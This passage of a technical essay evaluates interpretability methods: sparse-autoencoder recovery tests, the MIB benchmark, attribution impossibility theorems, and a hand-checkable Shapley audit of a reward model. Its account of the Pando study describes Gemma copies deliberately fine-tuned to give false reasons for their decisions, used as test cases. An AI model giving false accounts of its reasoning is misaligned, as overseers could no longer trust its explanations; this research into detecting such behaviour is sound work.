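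Korznikov and colleagues ran a known-answer test for SAEs, much as Olshausen and Field had done for photographs. They built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave each SAE the correct number of latents. When some directions were active much more often than others, four types of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the directions, and the other three recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them frequently active ones. When all directions were active equally often, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while BatchTopK recovered 3 of the 3,200. A good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the right directions, and the best type of SAE can depend on how often each direction is active.

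The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) covers four tasks and five real language models. One part compares methods for finding the components that matter for a task. Attribution methods and methods that learn which components to keep did best. The other part compares methods for locating a variable in an activation vector. Distributed alignment search (DAS) did best, and SAE latents were no better than ordinary neurons.

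The benchmark changes a located variable and checks whether the model behaves as expected. DAS can pass this test by using a direction that the model doesn't normally use. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that later entries improved substantially by using non-linear functions to find the variable. Using such functions makes a random-weight control more important, because a flexible enough function can fit a hypothesis that the network doesn't implement.

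In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B to make yes-or-no decisions from ten named fields, such as a car's colour and horsepower. Each copy was trained to follow a random decision tree that used one to four fields, so the researchers knew the correct rule. Some copies also learned to give their true reasons, some learned to give false ones, and the rest were not trained to give reasons. The researchers then gave GPT-5.1 ten of a copy's decisions and, in most conditions, the output of one tool. GPT-5.1 wrote a rule for the copy's decisions, which GPT-4.1 used to predict 90 more.

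The table gives the percentage of correct predictions. The last column measures how well the rule identified the right fields for copies that weren't trained to give reasons.

| Information besides the ten decisions | No reasons | True reasons | False reasons | Fields found (F1, %) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RelP | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 | 78.4 |
| Gradient | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 | 73.6 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 | 62.1 |
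| SAE latents chosen by gradient | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 | 63.2 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 | 60.2 |
| The copy's own stated reasons | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 | 65.7 |
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 | 61.6 |

Asking the model worked best when it gave true reasons and worst when it gave false ones. Of the tools that use the model's internals, only the two based on gradients consistently helped. Zhong and colleagues examined why, using the score each tool gave each field. Whether a field belonged to the rule accounted for 56% of the variance in RelP's scores but only 2% in the logit lens's. The logit lens's scores depended mostly on which field was being scored, regardless of the rule.

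RelP's advantage is clearer for naming fields than for predicting decisions, because a correct prediction also requires the right thresholds. A program with no access to the model's internals predicted decisions almost as well as the best method that had access. The program relied on the fact that the answer was a decision tree, and took a vote among trees that fitted the ten examples. It scored 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5% in the three conditions.

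### A score that fits opposite behaviours

A method may be unable to answer some questions even when its calculation is exact. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this for methods that satisfy completeness and are linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is linear in this sense if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions of its features, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone.

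Three models with one feature show the idea. The baseline is 0 and the input is x = 1.

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Score of x | Output just around x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 1 | 1 | Rises |
| 3x up to x = 0.5, then 2 − x | 0 | 1 | 1 | Falls |
| 2x up to x = 0.5, then 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Stays the same |

With a single feature, completeness requires the score to equal the difference between the two outputs. That difference is 1 in every row, so the score can't show whether a slightly higher x would raise the output. A model that outputs 1 everywhere has a score of 0, even though it behaves exactly like the third model near x = 1.

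Bilodeau and colleagues generalised this to any number of features. Suppose someone uses a feature's score to decide between two descriptions of what the model does near an input, for example that the feature has no effect or that it has some particular effect. Sensitivity is the guaranteed chance of detecting the effect when it exists, and specificity is the guaranteed chance of reporting no effect when there is none. The theorem states that

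specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss achieves 0.5 for both, so the score doesn't guarantee better performance than guessing. The theorem applies only if the baseline extends beyond the neighbourhood and the class of models is flexible enough to behave differently inside and outside it. Neural networks are usually flexible enough, but linear models aren't.

The guarantee covers the worst case, and trained networks might be easier cases. The researchers therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tested whether the methods could tell if a small change in a feature would raise the output, and if it would have much effect at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every test. Gradients and LIME did much better on some tabular datasets, but every method was close to guessing on images, a hard test because each feature was a single pixel. *Sum-of-Parts*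 (2023) proves a different limit, which applies even to simple functions if they contain one group of correlated features, and shows that scoring whole groups can avoid it.

Bilodeau and colleagues advise defining the end question precisely and then querying the model directly. If the output can't change faster than the input, their formula gives a 92% chance that five random evaluations will detect a 1% change in output within a 5% change in one feature. For ten features changing together, a chance of more than 90% takes about 20,000 evaluations. The number of evaluations needed therefore rises quickly as the question gets broader.

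### An audit of Shapley scores on a reward model

The audit below uses invented rewards so that readers can check every number by hand. The prompt is "Can I mix bleach and ammonia?" The reward model gives 3 to response A, "No. Never mix them.", and 2 to response B, "Ask a chemist first." A developer suspects that the model prefers A only because it opens with a blunt "No".

Using Shapley scores to test whether the model would still prefer A without "No", or without "Never", requires a sensible way to remove words, a total that relates to the preference, and contributions that add up. It doesn't require locality, because the scores apply to the words of the input rather than to internal positions.

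The developer starts with the proposed test of adding a constant to the score. Like the earlier bonus for "please", a bonus of ten points whenever the prompt contains "bleach" would raise that word's score without changing the preference between responses. The method therefore fails the test if it scores words in the prompt as well as the response. The developer can fix this by holding the prompt fixed and scoring only the words in the response.

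The developer then chooses how to remove words, either by deleting them or by having a language model fill the gaps with plausible ones. Both methods leave "mix them" in place.

| Words kept | Reward after deletion | Average reward with plausible words |
|---|---|---|
| "No" and "Never" | 3 | 3 |
| "Never" | 2.6 | 3 |
| "No" | 1 | 2.9 |
| Neither | −2 | 2.5 |

With deletion, the Shapley score is ½(2.6 + 2) + ½(3 − 1) = 3.3 for "Never" and ½(1 + 2) + ½(3 − 2.6) = 1.7 for "No". When a language model replaces the words with plausible ones instead, the scores are only 0.3 and 0.2, because the model usually restores the warning. Deletion is the right choice here because the question is about a response without the word.

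If the contributions were additive, deleting "No" would lower the reward to 3 − 1.7 = 1.3, and B would win. The actual reward is 2.6, so A still wins. Deleting "Never" should lower the reward to −0.3 but actually lowers it to 1, and B wins in either case. Both predictions are off by 1.3, more than A's lead of 1, so the additivity test fails. The scores rank the two words correctly, but a developer relying on their size would have wrongly concluded that the suspicion was right.

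These deletions are an established test, and they show directly that A needs "Never" but not "No". However, "No. Mix them." contradicts itself, and its low reward may reflect that contradiction. Replacing "Never" with "Don't" would show whether the model depends on the word or on the warning.

For the known-answer test, the developer could write code that adds two points to the reward for any response containing "certainly". Shapley scores add up across functions, so the word must gain exactly two points. The test can therefore find a bug but not a false assumption. A harder version, also a proposal, adapts the approach of Zhong and colleagues to reward models. The developer trains a copy of the model on comparisons in which the response with "certainly" always wins, confirms that the copy learned the rule, and then checks whether the scores identify the word. The established control is to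 repeat the analysis on a model with random weights. If the words keep much the same ranking, the scores reflect the text rather than the training.

Deleting each word of a 200-word response in turn takes 200 runs, but deleting each pair of words takes 19,900. Shapley scores can still help choose which pairs to try.

### What the tests themselves assume

Benchmarks have structural assumptions too. Jonas and Kording accept that results on a microprocessor may not carry over to brains. But they argue that brains share many of the features that caused trouble, such as parts that change how they respond to their inputs, so there is little reason to expect the same methods to work better on brains.

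The SAEs in Zhong and colleagues' benchmark came from a public collection trained on the original Gemma models, before the fine-tuning that planted the rules. This mismatch may partly explain the SAEs' poor results. The rules also used fields named explicitly in the input, whereas a real model's reasons may involve concepts that never appear in the text. Zhong and colleagues argue that failure in such an easy setting is a bad sign for harder ones. Their argument is reasonable for methods that failed under suitable conditions, but less so for SAEs trained on a different version of the model. A test case with a known answer is most informative when it shares the structure that the method relies on in the target model.

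Passing every test doesn't prove an explanation right, because a rival explanation may pass the same tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example. An input is 0 or 1, two components A and B each copy it, and the output is 1 if either component is 1. A circuit with only A reproduces the model's output on every input, and so does a circuit with only B. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't settle which to choose, since the two are the same size.

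A further experiment can separate the circuit with only A and the circuit with only B from the correct one, which includes both. If X is 0 and a researcher sets A to 1, the model outputs 1, but the circuit with only B predicts 0. Setting B to 1 instead rules out the circuit with only A in the same way. The right experiment is obvious here because the whole model can be described in one sentence. In a large network, where a backup path may be active only in some contexts, researchers don't know in advance which interventions would expose it.
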